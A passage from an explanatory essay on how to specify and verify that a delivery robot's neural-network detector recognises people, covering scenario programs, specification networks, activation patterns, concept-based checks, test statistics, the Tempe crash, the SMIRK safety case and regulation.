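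The measured distances support a weaker conclusion about the simulator's accuracy. One test passed in simulation with a smallest distance of 5.85 metres, but on the track the smallest distance was 1.94 metres. Another test, repeated five times, had smallest distances from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. When Fremont and colleagues fed recorded track conditions back into the simulator, the car's path and timing still differed so much that they concluded simulation alone could not provide guarantees for the real car.

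The causes of the failures matter most to the robot's engineer. Fremont and colleagues attribute four of the six unsafe runs to planning, because the software switched back and forth between yielding and going first. They attribute one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path. Only the collision came from perception, when the software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The study shows that dangerous situations from simulation can recur on a track. But the software detected obstacles with a laser scanner, not a camera, so the study doesn't show how often a camera detector that misses simulated people will miss real ones.

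### Finding the same scenes in recordings

The engineer can also look for real images that already show the scene. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) uses the Scenic program as a search query. An image matches if the program has a nonzero probability of producing the arrangement in its labels. The labels must state the position, direction and type of each object, and a solver checks them against the program step by step. The image may contain additional objects, so the search has to try different pairings of objects in the program with objects in the labels.

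Searching photographs partly makes up for the limits of the library. A search for a `Pedestrian` beside a `Van` returns photographs of real people in real clothes, including people whose bodies the library doesn't contain. If the detector misses people in simulated scenes but finds them in all the matching photographs, the simulator is a likely cause. If no photographs match, the engineer's collection has a gap.

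Kim and colleagues tested the search on 700 images from nuScenes. Three people agreed that 42 of the images showed a pedestrian in a junction who was facing the car or crossing its path. The algorithm returned these and 16 more. Eight of the 16 were matches that the people had overlooked. The other eight did not match, and were returned because the labels wrongly placed a pedestrian in the junction instead of on the pavement beside it.

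*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extends the search to video. The first frame must match the program's starting positions, and everyone must then behave, for a minimum number of frames, in a way the program allows. On 20 clips, the algorithm was right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for GPT-4o and 45 per cent for Claude 3.5, two general-purpose AI models that received the video and a description in words. The algorithm was right on all five clips tested for a pedestrian walking in the car's lane.

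The comparison is uneven because the algorithm worked from labels, while the AI models had to interpret the images. Both models are also old. The algorithm's mistakes again came from labels, such as a car whose recorded manoeuvre switched from a left turn to a right turn. Its running time grows steeply with the number of objects in the program. With eight objects there can be 40,320 pairings, and the search reached its ten-second limit.

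A scene graph is a coarser form of query. It represents objects as points and relations such as "behind" or "next to" as links between them. The engineer can search for a person linked to a van by "behind" without giving exact positions, but the same link can describe somebody half in view or completely hidden.

Neither study by Kim and colleagues ran a detector on the images it found, so neither shows how many simulated misses recur in real photographs. The robot's manufacturer could run that experiment with its own recordings, but the search uses only the labels. If the annotators overlooked the person behind the van, the search won't return that image, even though it is the kind the manufacturer most needs to find.

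## Borrowing a definition from another network or from named concepts

Annotators can only label images they have seen, whereas a neural network gives an answer for any list of 8,112 numbers. The engineer could therefore let a second network decide which images contain a person. Xie and colleagues, who argued that a pixel-level definition of a stop sign would already be a detector, accept the consequence and use a detector as the definition. They call it a specification network. If h is such a network, the claim becomes

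for all x: h(x) = person ⇒ f(x) = person

### Checking one network against another

Both networks consist of weighted sums and simple units such as ReLUs, so a verifier can translate them into one set of formulas with a shared input. It then searches for an image where h outputs "person" and f outputs "no person". If no such image exists, the claim is true. Cordeiro and colleagues note that most verifiers' query languages describe only one network at a time. Xie and colleagues extended the verifier Marabou to accept several. The engineer could also merge f and h into a single network with two outputs.

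The two-pixel detector has the score

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − 0.5 · ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

and answers "person" if this is positive. Suppose the reference network answers "person" whenever the two pixels add up to more than 0.8. The verifier returns the counterexample (0.9, 0), where the detector's score is −0.05, and somebody has to look at the image to decide which network is wrong. If the engineer raises the reference network's limit from 0.8 to 1, the verifier proves the claim. But in the images of the person in the pale coat, the two pixels add up to 0.9, so these images no longer count as showing a person. The claim became provable because it now covers fewer people.

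Xie and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and on ten kinds of German traffic sign. For each digit or sign, they trained one network to name the class of an image and a second to recognise only that class, and they repeated this five times. The networks had three hidden layers of at most 12 units each, and the sign images had 16 × 16 pixels. The verifier proved the claim every time for the signs, but for the digits it found a counterexample in every case except one, where it ran out of time.

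Xie and colleagues believe the low resolution of the signs explains the difference. A reference network that never answered "yes" would also lead to a proof, so an inspector should check how many real signs each reference network recognises.

The claim also covers images that look like television static. If h answers "person" for some pattern of static, f has to do the same. To exclude such images, Xie and colleagues suggest an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Autoencoders usually rebuild familiar kinds of images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the engineer can limit the claim to images with

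‖x − a(x)‖ ≤ ε

where a(x) is the rebuilt image. Xie and colleagues tried this on a different requirement, that a digit network should be confident in its answers. Without the autoencoder, they couldn't find a single counterexample that looked close to a real digit. With it, the counterexamples became much more meaningful. For the robot, this condition could also exclude people. If the autoencoder's training photographs contained hardly any wheelchairs, it would probably rebuild a wheelchair user badly, and the claim would no longer cover that image.

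### People whom both networks miss

Suppose f misses 2 per cent of people and h misses 3 per cent. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.06 per cent of people. If h misses everyone whom f misses, the figure is 2 per cent. For 100,000 photographs of people, this means:

| | Independent errors | Complete overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed by f | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Missed by h | 3,000 | 3,000 |
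| Missed by both | 60 | 2,000 |
| Counterexamples to the claim | 1,940 | 0 |

If the errors are independent, the verifier can't prove the claim, because 1,940 of these photographs are counterexamples. A proof is possible only if h misses everyone f misses. Such a proof would guarantee that f misses no more people than h does, here 3,000, but it wouldn't guarantee that f recognises any of those 3,000.

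Independent errors are still better for the engineer, because she can see from the counterexamples what to fix. If she retrains f until it finds all 1,940 people, it will miss only 60, unless retraining introduces new errors. The verifier won't report a new error if h misses the same person.

Xie and colleagues recommend training the specification network on different data to avoid systematic errors, preferably with a different architecture and different training settings. This helps, but some people are hard for any network to recognise. Suppose wheelchair users make up 1 per cent of people and each network misses half of them, while the overall miss rates stay at 2 and 3 per cent. Even if the two networks' errors are independent among wheelchair users and among everyone else, both networks miss the same 0.29 per cent of people, almost five times the 0.06 per cent calculated above. Nearly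 nine-tenths of those people use wheelchairs. Training on different datasets doesn't solve this if all the datasets contain few wheelchair users.

The engineer can estimate the overlap by running both networks on labelled photographs and counting the people both miss. This count leaves out anyone the annotators also missed.

### Learning the precondition from the detector's own layers

A reference network as large as the detector doubles the size of the verification problem, and the computation needed can grow far more than twofold. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) avoid this by attaching a small classifier to a late layer of the network being verified. They applied the method to a network developed by Audi that computes, from images of the road, the next point a car should steer towards. One requirement was that the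 network's output never directs the car far to the left when the road bends to the right.

"The road bends to the right" is as hard to define in pixels as "a person is in view". Cheng and colleagues start with images that people have labelled as showing such a bend or not. They run a steering network on each image, record the numbers in a late layer, and train a small classifier, which they call a characteriser, to predict the label from those numbers. The verifier then searches for a set of late-layer numbers for which the characteriser outputs "bends right" and the rest of the steering network outputs "far left". It can ignore the earlier layers, because if no set of numbers produces both outputs, no image can either.

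Requiring a proof to cover every possible set of numbers is usually too strict. Cheng and colleagues therefore record the lowest and highest value that each unit takes on the training images, and sometimes also the range of differences between neighbouring units. The verifier considers only numbers within these ranges. While the car is driving, a monitor raises a warning if the layer's values leave them. Computer scientists call this an assume-guarantee argument, because the proof assumes that the values stay within the ranges and holds only while they do.

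With training images from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, the method could rule out "far left" but not "straight ahead" when the road bends to the right. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the steering network itself caused the second result.

The characteriser can also be wrong. Let γ be the probability that an image has the property but the characteriser rejects it. Cheng and colleagues claim only a statistical guarantee with probability 1 − γ, provided the network behaved safely on the characteriser's training images. This number could be misleading for the robot. If 5 per cent of its images contain a person and the characteriser misses 3 per cent of those, γ is 0.15 per cent and the guarantee is 99.85 per cent. In a quieter building, where only one image in 1,000 contains a person, the same characteriser gives 99.997 per cent. The guarantee improves because people are rarer, so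 an inspector should ask what share of the images containing people the characteriser misses.

For some properties, the late layer doesn't contain enough information. Cheng and colleagues tried to train a characteriser to recognise other road users in adjacent lanes, but it did little better than chance. They suggest that the steering network discards information it doesn't need for its output. A late layer of a person detector should contain plenty of information about people, but the characteriser can only use what the detector has kept. If the earlier layers turn a wheelchair user and a luggage trolley into the same numbers, neither the detector nor the characteriser can tell them apart. Training the characteriser on different photographs can't correct this.

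### Activation patterns as a definition

Geng and colleagues also use the detector's internal state, but they don't train a second classifier. A ReLU unit is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Images of the same class often put many units into the same state, so Geng and colleagues define the class by one list of units that must be active and another of units that must be inactive.

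To find the pattern for "person", the engineer runs the detector on, for example, 1,000 labelled photographs of people and counts how often each unit is active. She then chooses a share δ, say 0.99. A unit that is active in at least 990 photographs must be active in the pattern, and one that is active in at most 10 must be inactive. All other units can be either. Lowering δ constrains more units, so fewer images follow the pattern.

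The verifier then has to prove

for all x that follow the pattern: f(x) = person

The pattern makes this easier, because the verifier doesn't have to split into two cases for a unit whose state is fixed.

Geng and colleagues counted how many of the 10,000 MNIST test images follow the pattern for their own digit, and how often an image follows the pattern for another digit. Added up over all ten digits, the results are:

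| δ | Follow their own digit's pattern | Follow another digit's pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

For the digit 1 at δ = 0.99, the verifier proved that the network classifies every image that follows the pattern as a 1. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of that digit (84 per cent), whereas balls around the training images had covered none. The verifier also proved that no image can follow the patterns of two different digits at δ = 0.99. At δ = 1, however, Geng and colleagues could construct an image that follows both patterns for any pair of digits.

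The method did less well on CIFAR-10 photographs. At δ = 1 there was no pattern. At δ = 0.9 and a radius of 0.12, or about 31 brightness steps, the verifier proved 3 of 7 cases, and each proof ruled out only one wrong class. For digits, only 8 per cent of test images follow their own pattern at δ = 0.9, so the patterns for photographs may also describe few photographs.

Geng and colleagues, with some reservation, call the pattern for the digit 1 a reasonable machine-checkable definition of that digit. I think "definition" is the wrong word for the robot's purposes, because the pattern describes how this particular detector usually responds to people. An image of a person the detector misses probably triggers a different response and falls outside the pattern, and a verified pattern can't contain any such image. Retraining the detector also changes the pattern, although people look the same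 as before.

Two papers from 2024 continue this line of work. *AutoSpec* presents a system that generates specifications directly from data, and *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* builds on the activation patterns. Both reduce the need to write specifications by hand, but their sources, the data and the trained network, don't include people who are missing from the data.

### Rules about arms and eyes

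The engineer can also write rules about body parts and train small models to find those parts. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, tested the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person. If the network's inner layers respond to an arm but the detector reports nobody there, the detector has probably missed someone.

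The experiments used two existing detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1, with a small model attached to an inner layer for each of five concepts: eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle. For every pixel, each model estimates how strongly its concept is present, from 0 to 1. The detector's boxes supply a similar number for "person".

Ordinary logic would turn these numbers into true or false, usually at 0.5. Fuzzy logic keeps the values in between. If a is the value for "body part" and b the value for "person", one version of the rule "body part implies person" has the truth value

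1 − a + a · b

For a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, this is 0.28, so the rule is largely violated. For a = 0.49 and b = 0.2, it is 0.61. In ordinary logic with a threshold of 0.5, the second case would not violate the rule, because 0.49 counts as "no body part".

Schwalbe and colleagues used low truth values as an alarm on photographs from a public collection. They counted an image as faulty if at least half the pixels in some 33 × 33 pixel window belonged to people the detector had missed. For EfficientDet, the alarm could flag at least 98 per cent of the faulty images while at least 60 per cent of its alarms were correct.

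This result is weaker than it sounds. Schwalbe and colleagues also report the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the alarm separates faulty images from sound ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best areas were 0.70 for EfficientDet and 0.63 for Mask R-CNN. At 0.70, an alarm that finds 98 per cent of the faulty images must also go off for more than a quarter of the sound ones. Fuzzy logic did slightly better than ordinary logic.

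The rule depends on the small models, which located the body parts poorly. For EfficientDet, the overlap between the predicted and labelled areas was 34 per cent for eyes and 14 per cent for ankles. Inspection of Mask R-CNN's worst cases suggested that it confuses features of people with those of animals and puppets. Like Cheng and colleagues' characteriser, the small models also depend on the detector's inner layers, so the alarm stays off if those layers don't respond to the arm.

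Schwalbe and colleagues call their method verification, but it evaluates the rule on one image at a time and, as they acknowledge, proves nothing about other images. The robot could still use it to slow down whenever it detects an arm without a person. *CFM* (2026) describes a newer model that assigns named concepts to small regions of an image and infers which concepts are parts of others from how often they occur together. An engineer could use it to find candidates for such rules, but a relation learned from photographs may reflect which photographs the developers collected.

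### Concepts described in words

Training a model for each body part requires labelled examples. Vision-language models, which learn from images with captions, can instead recognise concepts from a written description. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) uses one such model, CLIP, to give meaning to a formal specification language.

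CLIP turns an image or a sentence into a list of 512 numbers, and its training makes the lists for an image and its caption similar. To represent "metallic", Mangal and colleagues average the lists for several sentences such as "a photo of a metallic object". The more similar an image's list is to this average, the more strongly the concept counts as present. An engineer can then write requirements such as

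f(x) = truck ⇒ wheels > ears

which means that whenever the network answers "truck", the concept "wheels" has to be more strongly present than "ears".

They checked such requirements on ResNet18, an image classifier with ten classes. To avoid including CLIP's image network in the proof, they trained a linear conversion from ResNet18's late-layer numbers to CLIP's. The verifier then handled only linear formulas and took at most a few seconds per requirement. The requirements held only in small regions of the space of late-layer numbers. Of the 11 regions tested for trucks, two met every requirement only because each contained a single input.

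Mangal and colleagues state that their proofs are "sound only with respect to the interpretation" that CLIP gives each concept. The conversion adds another source of error. In one example, ResNet18 classified an aeroplane as a ship. CLIP recognised the aeroplane from the image itself, but classified it as a ship when given ResNet18's converted numbers instead. An independent reference network should catch this kind of mistake, but using the examined network's own numbers hid it.

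The requirements Mangal and colleagues report are necessary conditions, like Salay and Czarnecki's 8-foot rule, so they don't address missed people. For that, the engineer needs rules saying that if an image contains certain concepts, the network must answer "person". The language allows such rules, and Mangal and colleagues tried some, but their main results concern necessary conditions.

Some of the same researchers later used these concepts to find faults instead of proving properties. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) compare the concepts in a new image with those in images the network had classified correctly or incorrectly. The comparison identified misclassified images with about 80 per cent accuracy. If that rate applied equally to right and wrong answers, and the network was wrong on 33 of 1,000 images,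 the check would catch about 26 errors and raise about 193 false alarms, causing the robot to make many unnecessary stops.

### Stronger vision-language models

CLIP dates from 2021, and newer models recognise far more. A current model could follow the manufacturer's labelling instructions, for example by counting people behind glass but not people on posters. It would probably miss fewer people than a reference network trained on one collection of street photographs.

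Researchers can also test more directly whether a model's internal numbers represent a concept. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers found a direction in each model's internal numbers for each of six colours, shifted the numbers along it, and checked whether the model's perception of the colour changed. A similar test for "person" would be better evidence than a correlation, but it would cover only the images tested.

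A stronger reference doesn't supply the missing specification, however. To show that the new reference h finds everyone, the engineer would have to prove

for all x in P: h(x) = person

which is the original claim about a different network. She can test h on more photographs and ask people to review its mistakes, but a third network would only raise the same question again.

The models' size is a more immediate problem. The smallest of the three open models has more than fifty times as many parameters as VGG-16, one of the largest networks in the 2026 verification competition. The engineer could use such a model to label photographs and train a smaller reference network on the labels, but the smaller network would add errors of its own.

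Formal checks on the text a model writes avoid the size problem, but they don't compare that text with the image. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system for medical reports. A language model turns the report's findings into logical statements, and a solver checks whether the diagnosis is consistent with them. On the robot, a similar check could catch a model that reports "legs below a parked van" and concludes "nobody there". If the model misses the person and reports "an empty pavement", the same conclusion passes the check.

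### An agreed public reference

Xie and colleagues suggest that researchers and companies could share specification networks in public repositories, and that regulators or testing organisations such as Germany's TÜV could provide them. A regulator could then require every delivery robot's detector to find everyone whom version 3 of its specification network finds. This requirement is exact, even though nobody can read the network the way they can read the ACAS Xu table. If somebody discovers that version 3 misses wheelchair users, the regulator can publish version 4, and every manufacturer has to repeat its proof.

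A proof would also let manufacturers share the cost of testing. If the regulator tests the reference on thousands of photographs of wheelchair users and finds that it misses 3 per cent of them, any detector proved against it misses at most the same 3 per cent, as long as the proof covers those photographs. The regulator could afford a much larger and more varied collection than one manufacturer could, with separate results for children, wheelchair users and people in the dark. I think this is the best argument for a reference network, because it doesn't require the network to be right about everyone.

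Current detectors would probably fail such a requirement, as the digit networks did, so manufacturers would have to train detectors to meet it. Those detectors might imitate the reference, including its mistakes, and robots from different companies would then miss the same people. The regulator could reduce this risk by testing each detector on secret photographs. It would also have to keep the reference small enough for verifiers to handle, so the official definition of a person would exclude some people whom the best available models can find.

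## Judging a claim that a system recognises people

A regulator who publishes a reference network has to decide which people the network must detect. An inspector can avoid that decision by asking for a claim about the robot's behaviour instead of its detector's output.

### Keeping a distance from everything

Seshia and colleagues write their minimum-distance rule for a vehicle in signal temporal logic, a formal language for quantities that change over time:

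G [vehicle moving ⇒ dist(x_vehicle, x_object) > Δ]

G means "at every moment", the two x's are positions, and Δ is the smallest distance allowed. The rule doesn't mention people, who count as objects like everything else. It applies only while the vehicle is moving, so somebody who walks up to the vehicle and touches it while it is stationary doesn't violate the rule.

The engineer can calculate the detection range that the rule requires. Suppose the robot drives at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. It then needs 1.2 seconds and 1.05 metres to stop. Somebody walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers another 1.8 metres in that time. If Δ is half a metre, the robot has to detect every object while it is still at least 3.35 metres away.

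A proof of the distance rule assumes that the robot detects every object. A laser scanner can miss a glass door, and a black coat reflects little of its light. Still, it is easier to test whether the robot detects every object than whether it detects every person, because an engineer can set up targets of known size, height and reflectivity and measure when the robot detects them.

In their 2017 paper, Seshia and colleagues recommend that a system monitor the assumptions its safety depends on. The calculation above assumes that nobody approaches faster than 1.5 metres per second. The robot can monitor this assumption by measuring speeds, and slow down when a jogger appears. But it can't monitor the assumption that it has noticed every object, because it has no measurements of an object it missed.

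Taken literally, the rule is also too strict. At half a metre on each side, a robot 60 centimetres wide needs an opening of 1.6 metres and can't get through an ordinary door. If it has parked 30 centimetres from a wall, it can never leave. The manufacturer will want a smaller distance for walls than for people:

G [moving ⇒ dist(robot, any object) > 0.1 and dist(robot, any person) > 0.5]

Now the robot has to tell people from walls, so the engineer needs P again. The engineer also needs P for any other rule that treats people differently from objects, such as waiting for a person to step aside but driving around a box. The manufacturer could instead make the robot move so slowly near every object that touching somebody would do no harm.

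### The Tempe crash

A self-driving car on a main road can't crawl past every object, so its software has to predict which objects will move into its path. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published what the software had recorded.

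The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 107 metres away, and tracked her until it hit her. The software classified every object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stays in place |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays in place |
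| 3.9 | vehicle | drives along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays in place |
| 2.5 | bicycle | rides along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stays in place, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The prediction depended on the class. The software expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane, and objects in the class "other" to stay where they were. Whenever the class changed, it discarded the object's earlier positions, which would have shown that she was moving across the road. Even when it classified an object as a pedestrian, the software didn't give it the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the pedestrian's measured movement, and only if it kept classifying the object as a pedestrian.

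Under the braking the software was allowed to use, a car needs roughly 42 metres to stop from 45 miles per hour, so the first detection left ample room to stop. By the time the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late. The software was also designed to delay braking for another second after that prediction, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The NTSB also faulted the human operator, who was streaming a television show, and the company's safety culture.

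An inspector who tested only whether the sensors noticed people would have passed this car. The inspector also has to check what the car does when the detector misclassifies a person or keeps changing its answer. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In the company's own simulation, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres and braked in time, but this tested only one case, and the developers already knew its outcome.

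### Counting encounters without a miss

An inspector can also rely on statistics. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, describe risk as the traditional measure of a classifier's correctness. It is the probability of a wrong answer, with each image weighted by how often it occurs:

risk = Σ μ(x) · error(x)

Here μ(x) is the probability that the camera records image x, and error(x) is 1 if the detector's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The engineer can estimate this sum without a formula for P by drawing a sample of images and having people judge each one. She learns only how often the detector fails on average, whereas Huang and colleagues wanted to prove that individual decisions are safe.

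For the robot, it makes sense to count encounters with people. Suppose the detector misses a person in a share p of encounters. The chance that it misses nobody in n independent encounters is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. It is close to 3/n, so statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. If the detector misses somebody during the test, the engineer needs more encounters to get the same bound.

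| Bound on the miss rate | Encounters needed, no misses | One miss | Two misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 630,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

A hundred robots that each meet 500 people a day would collect three million encounters in two months.

Such a count is easy to overinterpret. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, and concludes that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of completing the test. With 95 per cent confidence, the test shows only that the car fails at most three times per million miles on average.

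The encounters also have to be independent. At ten images a second, the robot records three million images of people in 83 hours. If each encounter lasts five seconds, these images come from 60,000 encounters, and the bound is one in 20,000 instead of one in a million. If all the encounters are with the same 400 office workers, and the detector's misses depend on what people look like, the sample is effectively 400 people. The bound is then 0.75 per cent of people, and the robot might miss those people every day.

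Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. A detector that misses one person in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a miss. If the manufacturer tests 20 versions with that same miss rate, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. An inspector should therefore ask how many versions failed before one passed.

The conditions during the test also have to match those in service. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. People in the lobby may learn that the robot always stops, and start stepping in front of it. Salay and Czarnecki note that dangerous situations are often rare, so a sample may contain too few of them. According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash. Even if none of those trips had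 involved a collision, the rule of three would only have given an upper bound on the collision rate of about one in 17,000 trips.

A second sensor can reduce the amount of testing needed. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one person in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. Confirming the one-in-1,000 rate for each sensor takes thousands of encounters, while confirming the combined rate directly takes millions. But if one in 100 of the camera's misses has a cause that also makes the scanner miss, such as heavy rain, the combined rate rises to at least one in 100,000. The inspector therefore needs evidence that the misses are independent, and collecting it may take as many encounters as testing the combined system.

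### A published safety case

Manufacturers usually combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the neural networks in SMIRK, an automatic emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator. It follows AMLAS, a University of York procedure that prescribes 34 documents, from requirements to test logs.

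The top requirement for the whole SMIRK system is that it brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. When the radar detects that the car will hit something within four seconds, a camera detector has to determine whether it is a pedestrian. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 kilometres per hour, the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, so the numerical targets apply up to 80 metres. These targets replace "all pedestrians" with an accuracy of 93 per cent within 80 metres and a miss rate of at most 7 per cent within 50 metres.

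Borg and colleagues replace P with a narrow set of operating conditions and a catalogue of human figures. The car drives on a country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. The simulator provides eight human figures and labels the images, which come from 616 scenarios for each figure.

One data requirement is that the images include every type of pedestrian who occurs under these conditions. But the list of types came from the simulator's catalogue, so the data could hardly fail this requirement. All the children in the catalogue are boys, all the road workers are men, and nobody uses a wheelchair.

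The developers trained the detector on three of the figures. Engineers who hadn't worked on the detector then tested it on three others, using 208,884 images. Within 50 metres, it missed the pedestrian in 0.18 per cent of the images.

SMIRK also has an anomaly check, an autoencoder that rejects images unlike the training data. Its purpose is to stop the car from braking for cones and cubes, and it did reject all such shapes in the tests. But it also rejected people. Within 50 metres, the miss rate rose to 3.2 per cent. The published breakdown by sex and age shows who was affected, because each group in this test contained only one figure:

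| Figure | Images missed by the detector | Missed with the anomaly check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

Nearly all the images in which SMIRK missed the child were from beyond 80 metres, where the requirements don't apply. The construction worker accounts for 92 per cent of the images that the anomaly check added to the misses. Nobody in the training data wore work clothes, which may be why the check treated him as an anomaly. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it keeps ignoring that object, whatever later images show. SMIRK nevertheless braked at the first opportunity in all 25 complete braking tests with pedestrians, four of which used the construction worker. Two tests still ended in a collision because the pedestrian started too close to the car.

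The anomaly check also affects another target. Originally, the detector could miss the pedestrian more than once in at most 1 per cent of all sequences of five images. The results use a limit of 3 per cent, which the complete system meets with 2.3 per cent, although it would have failed the original target.

The number of images is weak evidence of how well SMIRK would detect other people, because the test contained only three figures. Even if a detector finds all three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of people it misses is 63 per cent. An inspector can work this out because Borg and colleagues published their requirements, data and results, which few manufacturers do.

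The delivery robot's manufacturer couldn't adopt the 7 per cent target, because the robot has no driver. SMIRK assists a driver, who can still brake if it misses somebody, and Borg and colleagues took this into account when they assessed the hazard.

### What standards and law require

SMIRK's developers followed ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise even when every part works as designed, such as a detector missing a pedestrian. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. Under ISO 21448, a manufacturer identifies the conditions that could trigger such a hazard, tests the known dangerous scenarios, searches for unknown ones and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, including how to specify, collect and maintain datasets. The manufacturer still has to decide who counts as a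 pedestrian and how many misses are acceptable.

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the data used to train and test a high-risk system will have to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. SMIRK's data requirements have almost the same headings: relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. An inspector can check completeness only against a list of what the data should contain. As the SMIRK catalogue shows, this check proves little if the list comes from the same source as the data.

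Delivery robots generally count as machinery in the EU, not as cars. The Machinery Regulation of 2023, due to apply from January 2027, lets autonomous machines work outside a fenced area if they can detect people, animals and other obstacles that could create a risk. A manufacturer might meet this requirement with an obstacle sensor that doesn't distinguish between them. The regulation also calls for an outside body to assess safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is debatable whether that term covers a network that no longer changes after training.

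### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone is inadequate for powerful AI systems, because testers can overlook serious failures and a developer could hide a fault that is practically impossible to find. They propose "guaranteed safe AI", which has three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

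Their example specification is that an AI system never does anything that could plausibly harm a human. They admit that "harm" and "causation" are hard to formalise in general, but point to theoretical proposals and to definitions for particular uses. For the delivery robot, harm could mean touching a person with more than a certain force. This definition leaves "person" undefined, and the objection to the programme is that nobody can define such words formally. Salay and Czarnecki's attempt to define a person by legs, arms and heads supports this objection, as does the circularity argument, which Bollig restated in 2026.

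Sanjit Seshia doubted in earlier papers that anyone could specify perception tasks, and he later co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with 16 others. The two positions are compatible. In a world model, a person can be an entry in a list, with a position and a speed, and "the robot never comes within half a metre of a person" is then a simple formula. The engineer needs P again only when the proof has to cover the camera, because the world model must then include the images that a person can produce. The critics are right that this part is missing, but it belongs to the world model, not the safety specification.

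Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them, when no single one is adequate. Suppose the engineer gives a weight of 70 per cent to a definition of "person" that covers standing adults, and 30 per cent to one that also covers children. The verifier can combine the results for both, but neither definition covers wheelchair users, so no choice of weights protects them. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend that the world model include more possibilities than can really occur, where this is feasible. For a camera, that means allowing more images, and a proof becomes impossible once these include images that a correct detector should classify as "no person".

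Evidence from 2026 supports both sides. Clark Barrett, another of the 17 authors, helped settle the braking benchmark for grey images. The results concern a whole vehicle with a camera, as the programme demands, but the world model was a small generator trained on simulated frames, and the obstacle didn't move. The work shows what a verifier can do with a world model, but not how to obtain one that covers the people in a lobby.

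The objection is stronger for general-purpose AI than for the robot. The robot can harm people in a few ways, mostly by hitting them, and an engineer can describe these with distances and forces. An AI system that gives advice or writes software can do harm in ways that nobody has listed, so "harm" becomes as hard to specify as "person".

### Questions to ask of any certificate

*Which images does the claim cover?* The inspector should ask for the set of images in the exact form the verifier or tester used, whether a file of bounds, a scenario program or a generator. She can then bring ten of her own photographs, including a wheelchair user, a child and somebody half hidden by a van, and ask the manufacturer to show whether the claim covers each one. If the manufacturer can't tell, nobody knows which people the certificate covers.

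*Whose labels does it rely on?* The labels may come from annotators, a simulator or another network. If annotators produced them, she needs their instructions and an estimate of how many people in the images they missed. If a network produced them, she needs to know whether it was trained on the same photographs as the detector, or even uses the detector's inner layers.

*Which parameters vary, and which stay fixed?* Certificates usually list the ranges the engineer tested. The fixed values, such as SMIRK's clear daylight and limit of one pedestrian, can matter more. The inspector should also find out whether the robot can detect that it has left these conditions, and what it does then.

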